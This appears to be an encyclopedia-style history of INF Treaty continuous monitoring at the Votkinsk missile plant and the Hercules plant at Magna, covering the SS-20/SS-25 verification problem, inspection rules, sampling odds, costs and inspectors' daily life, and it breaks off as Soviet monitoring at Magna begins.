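# Continuous monitoring of missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna, and the Cargoscan dispute

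## The missile ban of 1987 and the problem of two similar missiles

From July 1988 to December 2009, American inspectors continuously monitored the gate of a missile plant in Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union and later Russia. Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Each team checked that the other country had stopped making a class of missile banned by the INF Treaty of 1987. Under this arrangement, called continuous monitoring, inspectors could examine what left the plant and patrol its fence, but not go inside. Monitoring at Votkinsk later continued under START I, a treaty on long-range weapons. The most serious dispute came in March 1990, over Cargoscan, an American X-ray machine that imaged missiles inside their railcars. Since 2023, writers on AI governance have proposed similar monitoring for AI chip factories and data centres.

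The Votkinsk plant had assembled a missile that the treaty banned, and it was still assembling a permitted one that looked much the same from the outside. Most of what happened at the plant's gate follows from this.

### What the treaty banned

The Soviet SS-20 missile, whose deployment began in 1976, made intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) a European crisis. *The Euromissile Showdown* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2020) recounts that the SS-20 could reach any point in Western Europe from Soviet soil, carried three warheads that could each strike a separate target, and travelled on a large truck that was easy to hide. In December 1979 NATO gave the Soviet Union four years to negotiate a solution. Without an agreement, NATO would station 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe. The talks failed, the first American missiles arrived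 in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power. He and President Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988.

Under the *INF Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987), the two countries gave up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had 18 months to destroy those with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the rest. The ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, as the two sides clarified in the spring of 1988, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *INF Treaty*. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, or ground-launched missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, which the two governments were discussing separately in the START negotiations.

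By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 654 of them SS-20s. The treaty had no end date and lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

Article VI prohibited producing or flight-testing the missiles from the day the treaty took effect, so that neither country could replace the ones it destroyed. It also prohibited production of the missiles' stages, the rocket sections that burn one after another in flight. Without that clause, a factory could have built the stages and assembled the missiles later.

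### Why a production ban is harder to check

Checking the destruction of missiles was laborious but simple in principle, because each government had declared the number, locations and dimensions of its missiles. The Soviet declaration listed 826 intermediate-range and 926 shorter-range missiles as of 1 November 1987. American teams then checked this declaration on site. Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the American inspection agency's official history, records 114 such inspections covering 129 Soviet sites in the 60 days from 1 July 1988. One team visited six sites and measured a randomly chosen missile of each type, and every later American team used those measurements as the standard.

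Just before the missiles were destroyed, an inspector confirmed their type and number, looking inside their containers if necessary. The inspectors watched the missiles burn or explode, and the two sides confirmed the result in writing. The number of missiles destroyed eventually had to equal the number declared.

A ban on production cannot be verified by this kind of subtraction, because a missile built in secret was never on a list. Inspectors have to show that no missiles are being made, and keep showing it for as long as the ban lasts. Missing a mobile missile is more serious, since it can go from the factory to a shed or a forest and stay there.

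The treaty excluded missile production plants from both the first round of inspections and the short-notice visits that followed, so the teams that counted missiles at bases could not also inspect the factories. Harahan notes that Votkinsk had no opening inspection like those made elsewhere. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American effort, conceded in a September 1988 interview that teams could become more confident about the specific sites they visited but could not go wherever they wanted in the country.

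Votkinsk was busy, and large cargoes routinely left it. A closed factory would have been much easier to monitor, because any large cargo leaving it would have been suspicious.

### Stages, canisters and railcars

The SS-20 had two stages and a front section that held the warheads. Both stages used solid fuel, which sits inside the motor casing from the time of manufacture. According to the data tables in the treaty, the first stage was 8.58 metres long and 1.79 metres across, and the second was 4.60 metres long and 1.47 metres across. The whole missile, including the front section, was 16.49 metres long.

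People outside the assembly hall rarely saw any of this, because the SS-20 travelled in a canister, a sealed tube also used to store and launch it. The canister was 19.32 metres long and 2.14 metres in diameter, and weighed 42.7 tonnes with the missile inside. The plant shipped the canisters to military units in special railcars, so an observer at the gate could not see the missile without opening both the railcar and the canister.

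The negotiators had foreseen part of this difficulty. They agreed to count any canister of the type used for a banned missile as a complete missile, unless its owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that no such missile was inside. Because the burden of proof lay with the owner, inspectors did not have to open every SS-20 canister they found. The rule did not cover an SS-20 inside another missile's canister, and another missile at Votkinsk had a canister that could hold one.

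### The SS-20 and the SS-25

That missile was the SS-25, which the Soviet Union called Topol. Its intercontinental range was beyond the treaty's upper limit, so the Soviet Union could keep making it. Harahan writes that the two missiles had physically similar first stages, and that their canisters were close in size and weight, as were the railcars that carried them out of the plant. But the SS-25 had three stages while the SS-20 had two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20's.

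The 2.87 metres does not match the 4.60 metres in the treaty's tables, probably because the two numbers measure different things. A solid-fuel stage has a straight-sided middle and curved ends. The U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, dated 21 December 1989, gives 307 centimetres as the length of the cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage. The 2.87 metres is presumably the same measurement on the SS-20. On these figures, the two stages differed by 20 centimetres, or about 7 percent, inside a tube more than 19 metres long.

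Soviet negotiators announced during the talks that they planned to keep producing missiles "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the SS-20, and the treaty allowed this through a narrow exception. A permitted missile could have one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, as long as the two were not interchangeable and the country did not build a second look-alike stage.

The SS-25's first stage had used up this exception, which is why the second stage mattered so much in everything that followed. An inspector at Votkinsk who glimpsed only a first stage could not tell whether the missile was lawful or banned, since both had first stages of roughly the same shape. The inspector had to measure the second stage or see enough of the missile to count its stages.

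Harahan writes that the Americans worried the Soviet Union might put an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister. The missile could then have left the plant among legitimate shipments and gone to a legitimate base. This was technically plausible because Soviet engineers had already derived the intermediate-range SS-20 from an intercontinental missile. According to *RSD-10 Pioneer (SS-20)*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, they based it on the first and second stages of the Temp-2S. That is evidence of capacity, not intent, but a verification system has to account for what the other side could do.

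### What satellites could not show

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had checked on each other mainly from a distance, using their own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means". The INF Treaty also relied on these, and it forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to use concealment that would impede verification.

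The treaty also required each side to display certain missiles so that the other could photograph them from above. Six times a year, for up to three years, either side could name a base for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, which on the Soviet side meant the SS-25. Within six hours, the host had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and bring the missiles out on their launchers. The missiles had to stay in the open until twelve hours after the request.

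This arrangement made launchers easy to count, and it might have exposed a launcher of the wrong kind. The SS-20's launcher had six axles, which the two governments later agreed inspectors could use to recognise it. But the missile itself stayed in its canister, so an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister on an SS-25 launcher would have looked exactly like an SS-25 from orbit.

Better cameras would not have helped distinguish the two missiles, because photographs show only surfaces and the difference that mattered was 20 centimetres of motor casing inside a closed tube. When the tube left Votkinsk, it was also enclosed in a railcar. The ban on concealment did not help, because the tube was the SS-25's ordinary launch canister, not a screen put up to defeat satellites.

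The procedures for inspecting missile bases show that the U.S. and Soviet governments did not expect anyone to identify a missile from the outside of its canister, even up close, although they had exchanged dimensions, weights and photographs of the banned missiles. They agreed on a neutron test for closed canisters that the host declared to hold an SS-25. Inspectors would place detectors no more than half a metre below the canister and compare the readings with reference measurements from two SS-20s and two SS-25s in their canisters. If any reading differed from the SS-25 reference by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. Even if all the readings matched, the inspectors could choose one canister at the site for opening.

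At Votkinsk, the agreed methods were X-ray imaging and, for a few missiles a year, opening the end of the canister. Like the neutron test, these required people and equipment within metres of the missile. The plant's exit was the obvious place for them, since every new missile had to pass through it before inspectors could lose track of it.

### The two plants and the two institutions

Votkinsk lies in Udmurtia, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. In 1988 it was a closed city of 100,000 people, and its Machine Building Plant had assembled three of the banned missiles, the SS-12, the SS-20 and the SS-23. The United States was not assembling any missile with a stage that resembled a banned one, so for reciprocity the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor a former production site. The site was Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, an industrial town of 22,000 people some 15 miles west of Salt Lake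 City. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 until June 1987, and it continued to make other rocket motors afterwards. Soviet inspectors there had to watch for a banned motor among ordinary factory traffic, but they did not have to distinguish between missiles as similar as the SS-20 and the SS-25.

Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency, part of the Department of Defense, on 15 January 1988 to send inspectors abroad and escort Soviet inspectors at American sites. Lajoie, an army officer and Soviet specialist who spoke fluent Russian, became its first director that February.

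Disagreements about what the treaty required went to the Special Verification Commission, a US–Soviet body that met in Geneva whenever either government asked. It could resolve compliance questions and agree on new procedures, including the characteristics of inspection equipment and how inspectors could use it. The commission produced the Memorandum of Agreement of December 1989, which included the 307-centimetre figure.

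## The rules for watching a factory gate, 1987–1988

American negotiators had originally asked to inspect much more than a factory gate. Their draft treaty of February 1982 called for strict verification but described no specific measures, according to a history that participants in the talks wrote for Brookings (2016). On 12 March 1987, they presented a detailed proposal that would let inspectors monitor declared missile facilities continuously, visit them at short notice, and visit "suspect sites", meaning any place in either country where the missiles might be kept. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed nine months later left out the suspect-site visits and let inspectors watch one missile plant in each country from the outside.

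### Why the United States gave up free access

Maynard Glitman led the American delegation in Geneva from 1985 to 1988. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, he said his team would think of a way to cheat on a proposed rule, tighten the rule, and the next day find a way around the tighter version. He called this the "nightmare, dream" syndrome. The team never reached a rule it could not defeat, so the process could have continued indefinitely.

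Each stricter rule also applied to American plants. Colonel Bob Linhard, who handled the treaty at the National Security Council, jokingly called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal. The American proposal had become so broad that the United States would have had to let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's factory if they demanded to check it for missiles. The same rule would have opened American weapons plants. Soviet negotiators noticed the problem and began to propose even more openness than the Americans had. Glitman believed they were trying to score propaganda points and would not have carried out some of what they offered.

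The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gave the Senate a drier account in March 1988, in a staff paper that Staples (1988) circulated as *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*. The Americans had proposed suspect-site visits when they expected each country to keep missiles carrying 100 warheads. In July 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to give up all of these missiles. The US government then weighed the value of such visits against the drawbacks of admitting Soviet inspectors to sensitive facilities and private property, and decided to stop short of "anywhere, anytime" inspections. The agency was writing for senators who would soon vote on the treaty, so it had reason to present the retreat as a deliberate choice. But Glitman gave much the same explanation years later, when he no longer had a treaty to defend.

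The United States wanted inspectors to have even less access to missile factories. The treaty exempted production plants from ordinary inspections "at the insistence of the United States for reasons of national security", according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988). This exemption also kept American inspectors out of the assembly halls at Votkinsk.

For a few months it looked as if nobody would monitor the factories. If both countries had kept some missiles, inspectors would have needed to count the new ones. After the two sides agreed to keep none and to stop production and flight tests, the Americans no longer considered plant monitoring essential, according to the paper that Staples circulated. Then, in October 1987, the Soviet negotiators said that inspectors would find it hard to tell the first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 apart by eye. They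 revived the American idea of monitoring a plant's exits and offered Votkinsk. Harahan's chapter on the monitored plants, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, adds that they proposed weighing, measuring and imaging railcars. The offer probably made it easier for the United States to accept continued production of the SS-25.

### What the inspectors could do

The treaty text, published by the U.S. Department of State, let each country station up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant from July 1988. At least two had to speak the host's language. The host could reject any proposed inspector within 20 days. Inspectors had diplomatic protection and could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant for leisure if their escorts agreed. Their own government paid for their stay, including food and housing.

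The inspected party had to maintain an agreed perimeter around its plant and choose one portal with at most one road and one rail line, no more than 50 metres apart. Any vehicle that could hold an intermediate-range missile, or the longest stage of one, had to leave through this portal. The site could have two other exits for smaller traffic, and the inspecting party fitted these with sensors. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter. Aircraft could land inside it only in an emergency, which prevented the inspected party from routinely flying cargo out.

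Outside the fence, the inspecting party could put up three buildings for its offices and computers, with a total floor area of 150 square metres, and a larger one for storage. It could install scales, vehicle sensors and surveillance systems, and the host could not interfere with them.

Most traffic needed little attention. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle at the portal, but they had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold a missile or its longest stage. The treaty also banned production of the SS-20's second stage, but that stage was little more than half as long as the first, so it could have left in a smaller vehicle without further inspection. The negotiators presumably accepted this gap because a complete missile also needed a first stage, which was large enough to require inspection.

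For anything larger and heavier, the plant had to declare in advance whether the load included a missile or stage at least as big as the banned one. If the plant said no, inspectors could look inside the vehicle, and the plant had to show them that any container or covered object that was large enough did not hold such a missile or stage.

If a shipment was declared to contain a missile, normally an SS-25 at Votkinsk, the inspectors had less freedom to examine it than they had with a crate of machinery. They could weigh the canister, measure it from outside and make an image of its contents, but they could open only a few canisters a year. These limits existed because the missile was lawful and the Soviet Union was entitled to protect its secrets.

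The negotiators wrote an imaging machine into the treaty before a suitable one existed. Glitman recalled suggesting an X-ray machine, half in jest. A scientist replied that one powerful enough to see through a canister would "cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". American engineers later built a suitable machine, called Cargoscan.

After each month, the team leader gave the host a report in English and Russian. It listed the number of vehicles carrying missiles or large stages and any measurements of their canisters. The host could add written comments, and both the team leader and an escort signed the report. Both sides therefore had the same record of what had left the plant and of any disagreements.

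### Thirteen years at most

The right to monitor lasted for 13 years from the treaty's entry into force, until June 2001. According to ADST's interview with Glitman, this limit was chosen because experts had estimated that the banned missiles would be obsolescent by about then, so a country that secretly built more would gain less from them. That reasoning was reasonable for the SS-20, which dated from the 1970s, but less convincing for any new missile designed in the 1990s, because the production ban had no end date and would continue after monitoring ended.

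Monitoring could also end early. From June 1990, both countries would lose the right to monitor if, for 12 consecutive months, neither assembled a missile with a stage resembling one of the banned missile's stages. The right would return if assembly resumed. Only the Soviet Union was making such a missile, so it could have ended monitoring at both Votkinsk and Magna by halting production of the SS-25 for a year. The rule made some sense, because without SS-25 shipments Votkinsk would have had no lawful missiles among which to hide a banned one. But the inspectors would have left, and the United States would have needed another way to find out whether assembly had resumed.

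Jim Timbie, a physicist at the State Department, telephoned Glitman at four in the morning, Geneva time, to complain that the delegation was making it possible for inspections to end before 13 years were up. Glitman does not name the clause Timbie objected to, but it was probably the 12-month rule.

### Opening eight canisters a year

Inspectors could look inside eight canisters each calendar year. The plant opened the front end of the canister and left the missile in place while the inspectors measured the length and diameter of its stages. They had to establish that the missile was not an SS-20 and that no more than one of its stages resembled an SS-20 stage. The treaty and the agency's March 1988 staff paper both give the number of openings as eight, though Glitman remembered "three [or] four times a year".

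Harahan describes the openings as a deterrent, because the inspectors chose canisters at random and the plant could not predict which ones. According to Glitman, sampling specialists said the number of openings was large enough for inspectors to be fairly confident of catching a banned missile. The actual chance depended on how many missiles left the plant and how many of them were banned.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 50 canisters leave in a year and inspectors open eight at random. If one contains a banned missile, the chance of finding it is 8 in 50, or 16 percent. If five do, it is easiest to start with the chance of missing them all. The first canister opened is innocent with probability 45/50, the second with probability 44/49, and so on down to 38/43 for the eighth. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.40, so the chance of finding at least one is about 60 percent.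 In general, with *N* canisters, *k* banned missiles and *n* openings, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The table also gives the result for four openings, the upper end of Glitman's recollection.

| Banned missiles among 50 canisters | Chance of finding at least one with eight openings | With four openings |
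|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 35% |
| 10 | 86% | 60% |

On these assumptions, inspectors would probably have missed a single smuggled missile but detected a sustained programme. If the plant had smuggled out one banned missile a year for 13 years, the inspectors would have had about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. At ten a year for six years, the chance of missing them all would have been less than one in 100,000. Those 60 missiles would have equalled less than a tenth of the 654 SS-20s the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty.

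The calculation assumes that the plant's staff cannot predict which canisters the inspectors will open. But the staff could also count the openings. If the inspectors used all eight by October, the staff would know that they could not open another canister until January. To keep an opening possible all year, the inspectors had to save at least one until the end of December. The imaging machine would reduce this problem, because inspectors could use it on every missile canister that left.

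### The plant that nobody had declared

Inspectors at the gate could see only what left the plant, so they would not have known if Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and stored them indoors. But the missiles would have been of little military use while they stayed there, and moving them out would have meant taking them past the inspectors.

A second plant was a more serious worry. The monitoring right covered any facility where a country assembled a missile with a look-alike stage. If the Soviet Union had openly started making SS-25s elsewhere, it would have had to admit American monitors there within six months. But if it had built SS-20s in secret, the United States could not have demanded to inspect the building, because it had given up suspect-site inspections. The inspectors at Votkinsk also could not find missiles that had left the plant before monitoring began.

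Critics raised the problem of hidden missiles when the Senate considered the treaty in January 1988. Senator Jesse Helms produced a 179-page document on the treaty's flaws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Opens Drive for Arms Pact Approval*, he also waved a secret paper that apparently concerned the number of SS-20s the Soviet Union would destroy. If the Soviet Union had more SS-20s than it had declared, watching a factory would not have revealed them. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact* reported that Secretary of State George Shultz conceded that no treaty could "fully guarantee compliance with its terms". He said the administration would immediately take any suspicious activity to the Special Verification Commission, which could discuss a suspicious building but had no power to open it.

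Thomas Halsted wrote that month in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that the leading role of on-site inspection was a major reason for the treaty's public support. To many Americans, he observed, "verification" meant "inspection". But the government's answer to the hidden-missile objection depended much more on what intelligence agencies could see from a distance.

The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* concedes that the United States could not be sure of finding every hidden missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of such certainty, and giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in the American interest. But the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being detected, so the missiles would not give it a militarily significant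 capability.

This argument relied on a standard that Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation in the first round of talks, described to the Senate. Verification was effective, he said, if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). By that standard, the system could miss a few SS-20s in a shed without failing.

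During the negotiations, the Americans at first opposed a Soviet request to destroy some missiles by launching them, because data from the flights could have helped the Soviets keep a secret stock of missiles reliable. They eventually accepted up to 100 such launches in the first six months of the treaty, with restrictions on the data the missiles could transmit.

The argument about training and bases was weaker for the SS-20 than for other banned missiles, because SS-25 units could lawfully run bases and train crews for a similar weapon. The treaty therefore required the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at SS-25 bases on request. Elsewhere, each country could make up to 185 short-notice inspections over the 13 years, but only at declared or formerly declared sites.

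Events in early 1990 gave reason to doubt that the United States would notice hidden missiles. East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s, a shorter-range type banned by the treaty, and the United States learned for the first time that three Soviet allies had them. Hafemeister puts the total at 72, in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. The US government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on destroying the missiles' front sections. Hafemeister notes that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned. Votkinsk had assembled SS-23s, but by its own account the Soviet Union had transferred these before American inspectors arrived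 at the plant.

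## American inspectors at Votkinsk, 1988–1989

Colonel Douglas Englund first visited Votkinsk in May 1988, when there was only an empty field in front of the missile plant's gate. He came back on 2 July with 18 other inspectors and joined five who had arrived in June to survey the site and book hotel rooms. The city was closed to foreigners, and the Americans were due to keep a team there for 13 years.

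Harahan's account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* shows that little was ready in the first weeks. The inspectors slept at a hotel in the city, and Soviet escorts took them 15 kilometres by bus to each shift. They worked in a temporary Soviet building on a compound of about 2.5 acres, 50 yards from the plant's main exit and beside the road and railway line leading out of it. On the first day they began patrolling the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checking every road vehicle and railcar that left.

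A duty officer and three inspectors watched the portal on each shift, day and night. American policy required inspectors to work in pairs so that each could confirm what the other reported.

### Officers and contractors

For the first six weeks, the On-Site Inspection Agency filled the shifts with teams it had trained to visit missile bases, sending a new team every 15 days. In mid-August, employees of Hughes Technical Services, a subsidiary of the Hughes Aircraft Company, began to take over. They eventually held up to 23 of the 30 places. The agency's own staff, mostly military officers, commanded the post and dealt with Soviet officials. Englund and Colonel George Connell, who both spoke Russian and had been military attachés in Moscow, took turns in command every three or four weeks.

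The Hughes group included civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, data specialists, medical staff and cooks. With only 30 places, everyone had to do more than one job. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, wrote in a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists that she also worked 12-hour shifts at the monitors several times a week.

A military task force had recommended contractors in December 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' text of Harahan's history, the task force's leader, Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, had been told to keep the new agency small. For *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* (1990), Trembley interviewed several people who had planned or run the post and found another reason for using contractors. Planners had at first expected to staff as many as six sites with up to 400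 people. The armed forces would have had to create new specialities and train people in them for work that few other units needed.

Jim Saunders told Trembley that contractors were cheaper because the military avoided those training costs, but he managed the Votkinsk contract for Hughes and had an obvious interest in saying so. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) put the daily cost at $500 for a contractor and $250 for a member of the armed forces. The office assumed about 15 three-week tours a year, with six weeks' pay for each tour to cover preparation and rest. On those assumptions, 23 contractors would have cost about $3.6 million a year more than 23 service members. Contractors were cheaper overall only if training and replacing military specialists would have cost more than that, which is possible for a single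 site needing so many different skills.

Hughes won the $1.8 million contract only in June 1988, after the treaty had taken effect, so the agency's own teams had to fill in. Under the 30-person limit, the people installing the equipment then took up places that the people operating it also needed. Saunders suggested allowing 40 to 45 Americans at future sites until installation was finished.

### One railcar through the gate

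Missiles left Votkinsk only by rail because the local roads could not carry such heavy loads. Plant officials first declared that a railcar with a missile was coming out. The car then stopped in the American area, where inspectors measured its outside. Two Soviet soldiers with Kalashnikov rifles accompanied every missile.

The inspectors then climbed into the railcar and shimmied along the canister to measure its length and diameter, as former inspector Justin Lifflander describes in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015). Soviet escorts and interpreters were present for every measurement. The inspectors wrote the results on a form that both governments had approved. They then compiled the forms into the monthly report, with one original for each side.

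These measurements could show that the canister was the right size for an SS-25, but not what it contained. To see inside, the inspectors had to use one of the eight openings they were allowed each year. The U.S. and Soviet governments later agreed that the "calendar year" in this rule began on the anniversary of the treaty's entry into force, so the allowance renewed each June.

When a canister was to be opened, the railcar went into a special building, where the plant's staff removed the canister's front cover. Inspectors could then shine a light along the missile. Lajoie said in *The INF Treaty*, a talk given about a year after inspections began, that they had difficulty seeing past the third stage. Finding a third stage was enough to rule out an ordinary SS-20. But the inspectors also needed to measure the second stage, so the United States was negotiating for an instrument that they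 could slide into the canister.

In the first treaty year, the Americans could look inside no more than eight missile canisters. For the rest, they relied on the canisters' dimensions and what the plant told them. Cargoscan, which would let them check every missile, did not start operating until March 1990, and the US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational until then.

### Sensors at the portal

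The sensors installed by June 1989 helped inspectors notice and sort traffic. Induction loops, wires buried in the ground that respond to metal passing over them, set off an alarm in the Data Collection Center whenever a vehicle left. The inspectors on shift sat in this small metal building and could watch the vehicle on closed-circuit television. Seals showed whether anyone had opened something that was supposed to stay shut. Traffic lights and barrier gates controlled the traffic so that inspectors could examine it.

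Infrared profilers on the road and the railway recorded the outline of each vehicle or load, and a computer compared it with the dimensions of an SS-20. The comparison helped inspectors pick out cargo large enough to need attention, but it didn't help them tell what a closed canister held.

The equipment was more elaborate than the job required. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, had developed it before the treaty to demonstrate how a missile plant might be monitored. Planners had assumed the Soviet Union would admit very few inspectors, so they wanted as much automation as possible. In one version, a few technicians would have maintained the site while inspectors in the United States watched it by satellite.

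The treaty allowed 30 people, but it left little time to design a simpler monitoring system. Hughes took Sandia's demonstration system apart and shipped it to Votkinsk before the engineering drawings were available. Englund told Trembley that the site had far more equipment than it needed and that installation had taken nearly a year as a result. The system included a scale for weighing road vehicles, although missiles never left the plant by road. Harahan writes that the United States decided not to install any scales there.

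The metal building was a standard transport shelter, but a contractor had modified it so that cranes could no longer lift it safely by its top corners. Soviet cargo aircraft loaded freight with overhead cranes and did not have enough headroom for another lifting method. The Americans borrowed sets of wheels from the army and flew them from Kentucky to Moscow to roll the shelters aboard, which cost nearly $100,000.

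### What the post cost

The On-Site Inspection Agency estimated that the monitoring system cost $12.4 million, excluding research, development and testing. Trembley also reports that the agency estimated the cost of transporting, installing, operating and supplying the post at more than $10 million from June 1988 to July 1989. The Soviet government had not yet sent some of its bills for preparing the site and moving people and cargo.

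The Soviet Union asked for about $1.06 million in airport charges for American inspection flights for the ten months to May 1989. The United States said it owed only $398,000, because the treaty obliged it to pay for fuel and servicing but not for the other items. Travel between Moscow and Izhevsk, the nearest airport to Votkinsk, was expected to add about $380,000 a year.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate was higher than the agency's. It estimated that the Votkinsk post had cost $45 million to $50 million to establish and would cost $10 million to $20 million a year to run, in 1990 dollars. Much of the difference is probably because the office counted the use of staff and aircraft that the government already had, and because Cargoscan was in place by the time it reported.

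Staffing was the main running cost. Each three-week rotation of 30 inspectors cost $600,000 to $700,000 in personnel expenses and $45,000 to $80,000 in travel. At 15 rotations a year, that comes to between $10 million and $12 million before spare parts or repairs. If the post ran for the full 13 years, the office's estimates imply a total of $175 million to $310 million.

Nobody had complete accounts of treaty spending. According to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Implementation* (1991), by Congress's auditors at GAO, agencies did not always record this spending separately, and the reported costs left out the salaries of full-time military personnel, some civilian employees and everyone on temporary duty. GAO also advised finding and hiring inspectors and linguists four to six months before a treaty took effect, which had not happened with Hughes.

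### Living at the gate

Soviet builders finished the permanent compound within the first year. It had three two-storey residences with a room for each inspector, an office building with space for meals and recreation, a warehouse and a sauna. The Americans brought the furniture. In January 1989 the US Air Force flew ten loads of cargo to Izhevsk, where it was about −39°C and the snow was three to four feet deep, according to the Federation of American Scientists' version of the history. More than 200 people attended the opening on 10 June, including the American ambassador and the plant's director. The director remarked that the two governments had been recreated in miniature at his factory gate, according to the same history.

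Food was harder to arrange than housing. The agency wanted to buy it locally, but Votkinsk could reliably supply little beyond bread and a few vegetables. The Americans then tried a Soviet organisation in Moscow that supplied foreign embassies. An order placed on 13 December 1988 arrived on 25 March 1989 with ten of the twenty items requested. The next order took 40 days and included less than a third of what the Americans had requested, plus seven items they had not ordered. A third order arrived in two weeks with half of what they had requested.

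After that, the agency brought most of the food from an American air base in West Germany. Inspectors arriving every three weeks carried 6,000 to 8,000 pounds of food and supplies.

Saunders said that the monitoring equipment rarely failed, but the stoves, refrigerators and ice machine often did, and no local business could fix them. Much of the equipment ran on American voltage and needed transformers. The wiring in the laundry was so poor that staff could run only one appliance at a time. The post's two telephone lines to the embassy in Moscow were unusable for parts of the year. Hughes had planned to update its inventory by modem, but had to send floppy disks out with departing inspectors.

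Everything from abroad also had to pass Soviet inspection, so in practice the Americans needed Soviet cooperation for nearly every spare part. Under the Memorandum of Agreement, the Americans gave at least ten days' notice of a shipment of monitoring equipment, with an inventory of each container. Soviet officials could examine the cargo in Moscow or at the plant, and the two sides had to sign a joint inventory before the Americans could install anything. Commander Charles Myers, one of the site commanders, told Trembley that officials impounded items they did not recognise or had not expected.

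Their movements were restricted too. Sanders wrote in November 1992 that inspectors had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, that the hosts refused about half of these requests, and that escorts stayed with them throughout. Thirty people spent most of their time on 2.5 acres. Sanders, who was spending her second Thanksgiving there, still called the posting "the adventure of all adventures". Many of the medical problems she treated were sports injuries.

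Relations with the Soviet staff made the confinement easier. The Americans invited Soviet officials and their families to a picnic on 4 July 1989. Most of the American inspectors were men, and the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired a group of young women with language degrees to work at the site. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that at least half a dozen marriages began at the post and that some people said INF stood for "International Nuptial Foundation".

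## Soviet inspectors at Magna, 1988–1990

Soviet inspectors in Utah watched for a rocket motor that the plant had stopped making in June 1987. Americans at Votkinsk climbed into railcars to measure canisters, but the Soviet inspectors had no equivalent of the SS-25 problem. They were there because the treaty gave both sides the right to monitor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, Hercules Plant Number 1 was the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever monitored continuously.

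The inspections still had some value, because Hercules was making other solid-fuel motors at the plant and presumably had much of what it needed to resume Pershing work. The Soviet inspectors' task was much simpler than the Americans' at Votkinsk, since a motor at Magna was in plain view once the truck or shipping container was open. The Moscow Times later understated the difference when it described the American task as "slightly more complicated".

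### A fence around the old Pershing plant

The plant was part of the Bacchus Works, a complex of several rocket motor plants belonging to Hercules, a private company. Lajoie said the former Pershing area had to be isolated from the rest. Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski, who ran the On-Site Inspection Agency's detachment at Magna, worked with Hercules to put up a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres. Soviet inspectors could patrol the fence, and traffic from the other plants did not have to pass them.

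Hercules kept making motors inside the fence, and 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles came and went each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists' text of Harahan's history. The United States built a portal road for the largest cargo, and smaller traffic could use two other exits. Votkinsk's only exits were one road and one railway line.

Hercules trained all its employees and senior managers on the treaty and security precautions. The treaty's inspection protocol required the escorts to include representatives of the plant, so Hercules staff accompanied the inspectors. A week before the Soviet team arrived, Lajoie visited Magna and praised the company's cooperation, which Harahan says followed a difficult start.

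The fence and the training protected work that stayed inside the plant. But the inspectors could examine any large motor that Hercules shipped from the fenced area, even one unrelated to the Pershing.

### Which cargo the inspectors measured

Colonel Anatoly Samarin's team of 22 arrived on 2 July 1988 and waited until after the 4 July holiday to begin work on the 5th. According to the Federation of American Scientists' version of the history, the inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals and made random foot patrols along the fence. At first they relied on their eyes, a measuring tape and a fixed measuring rod.

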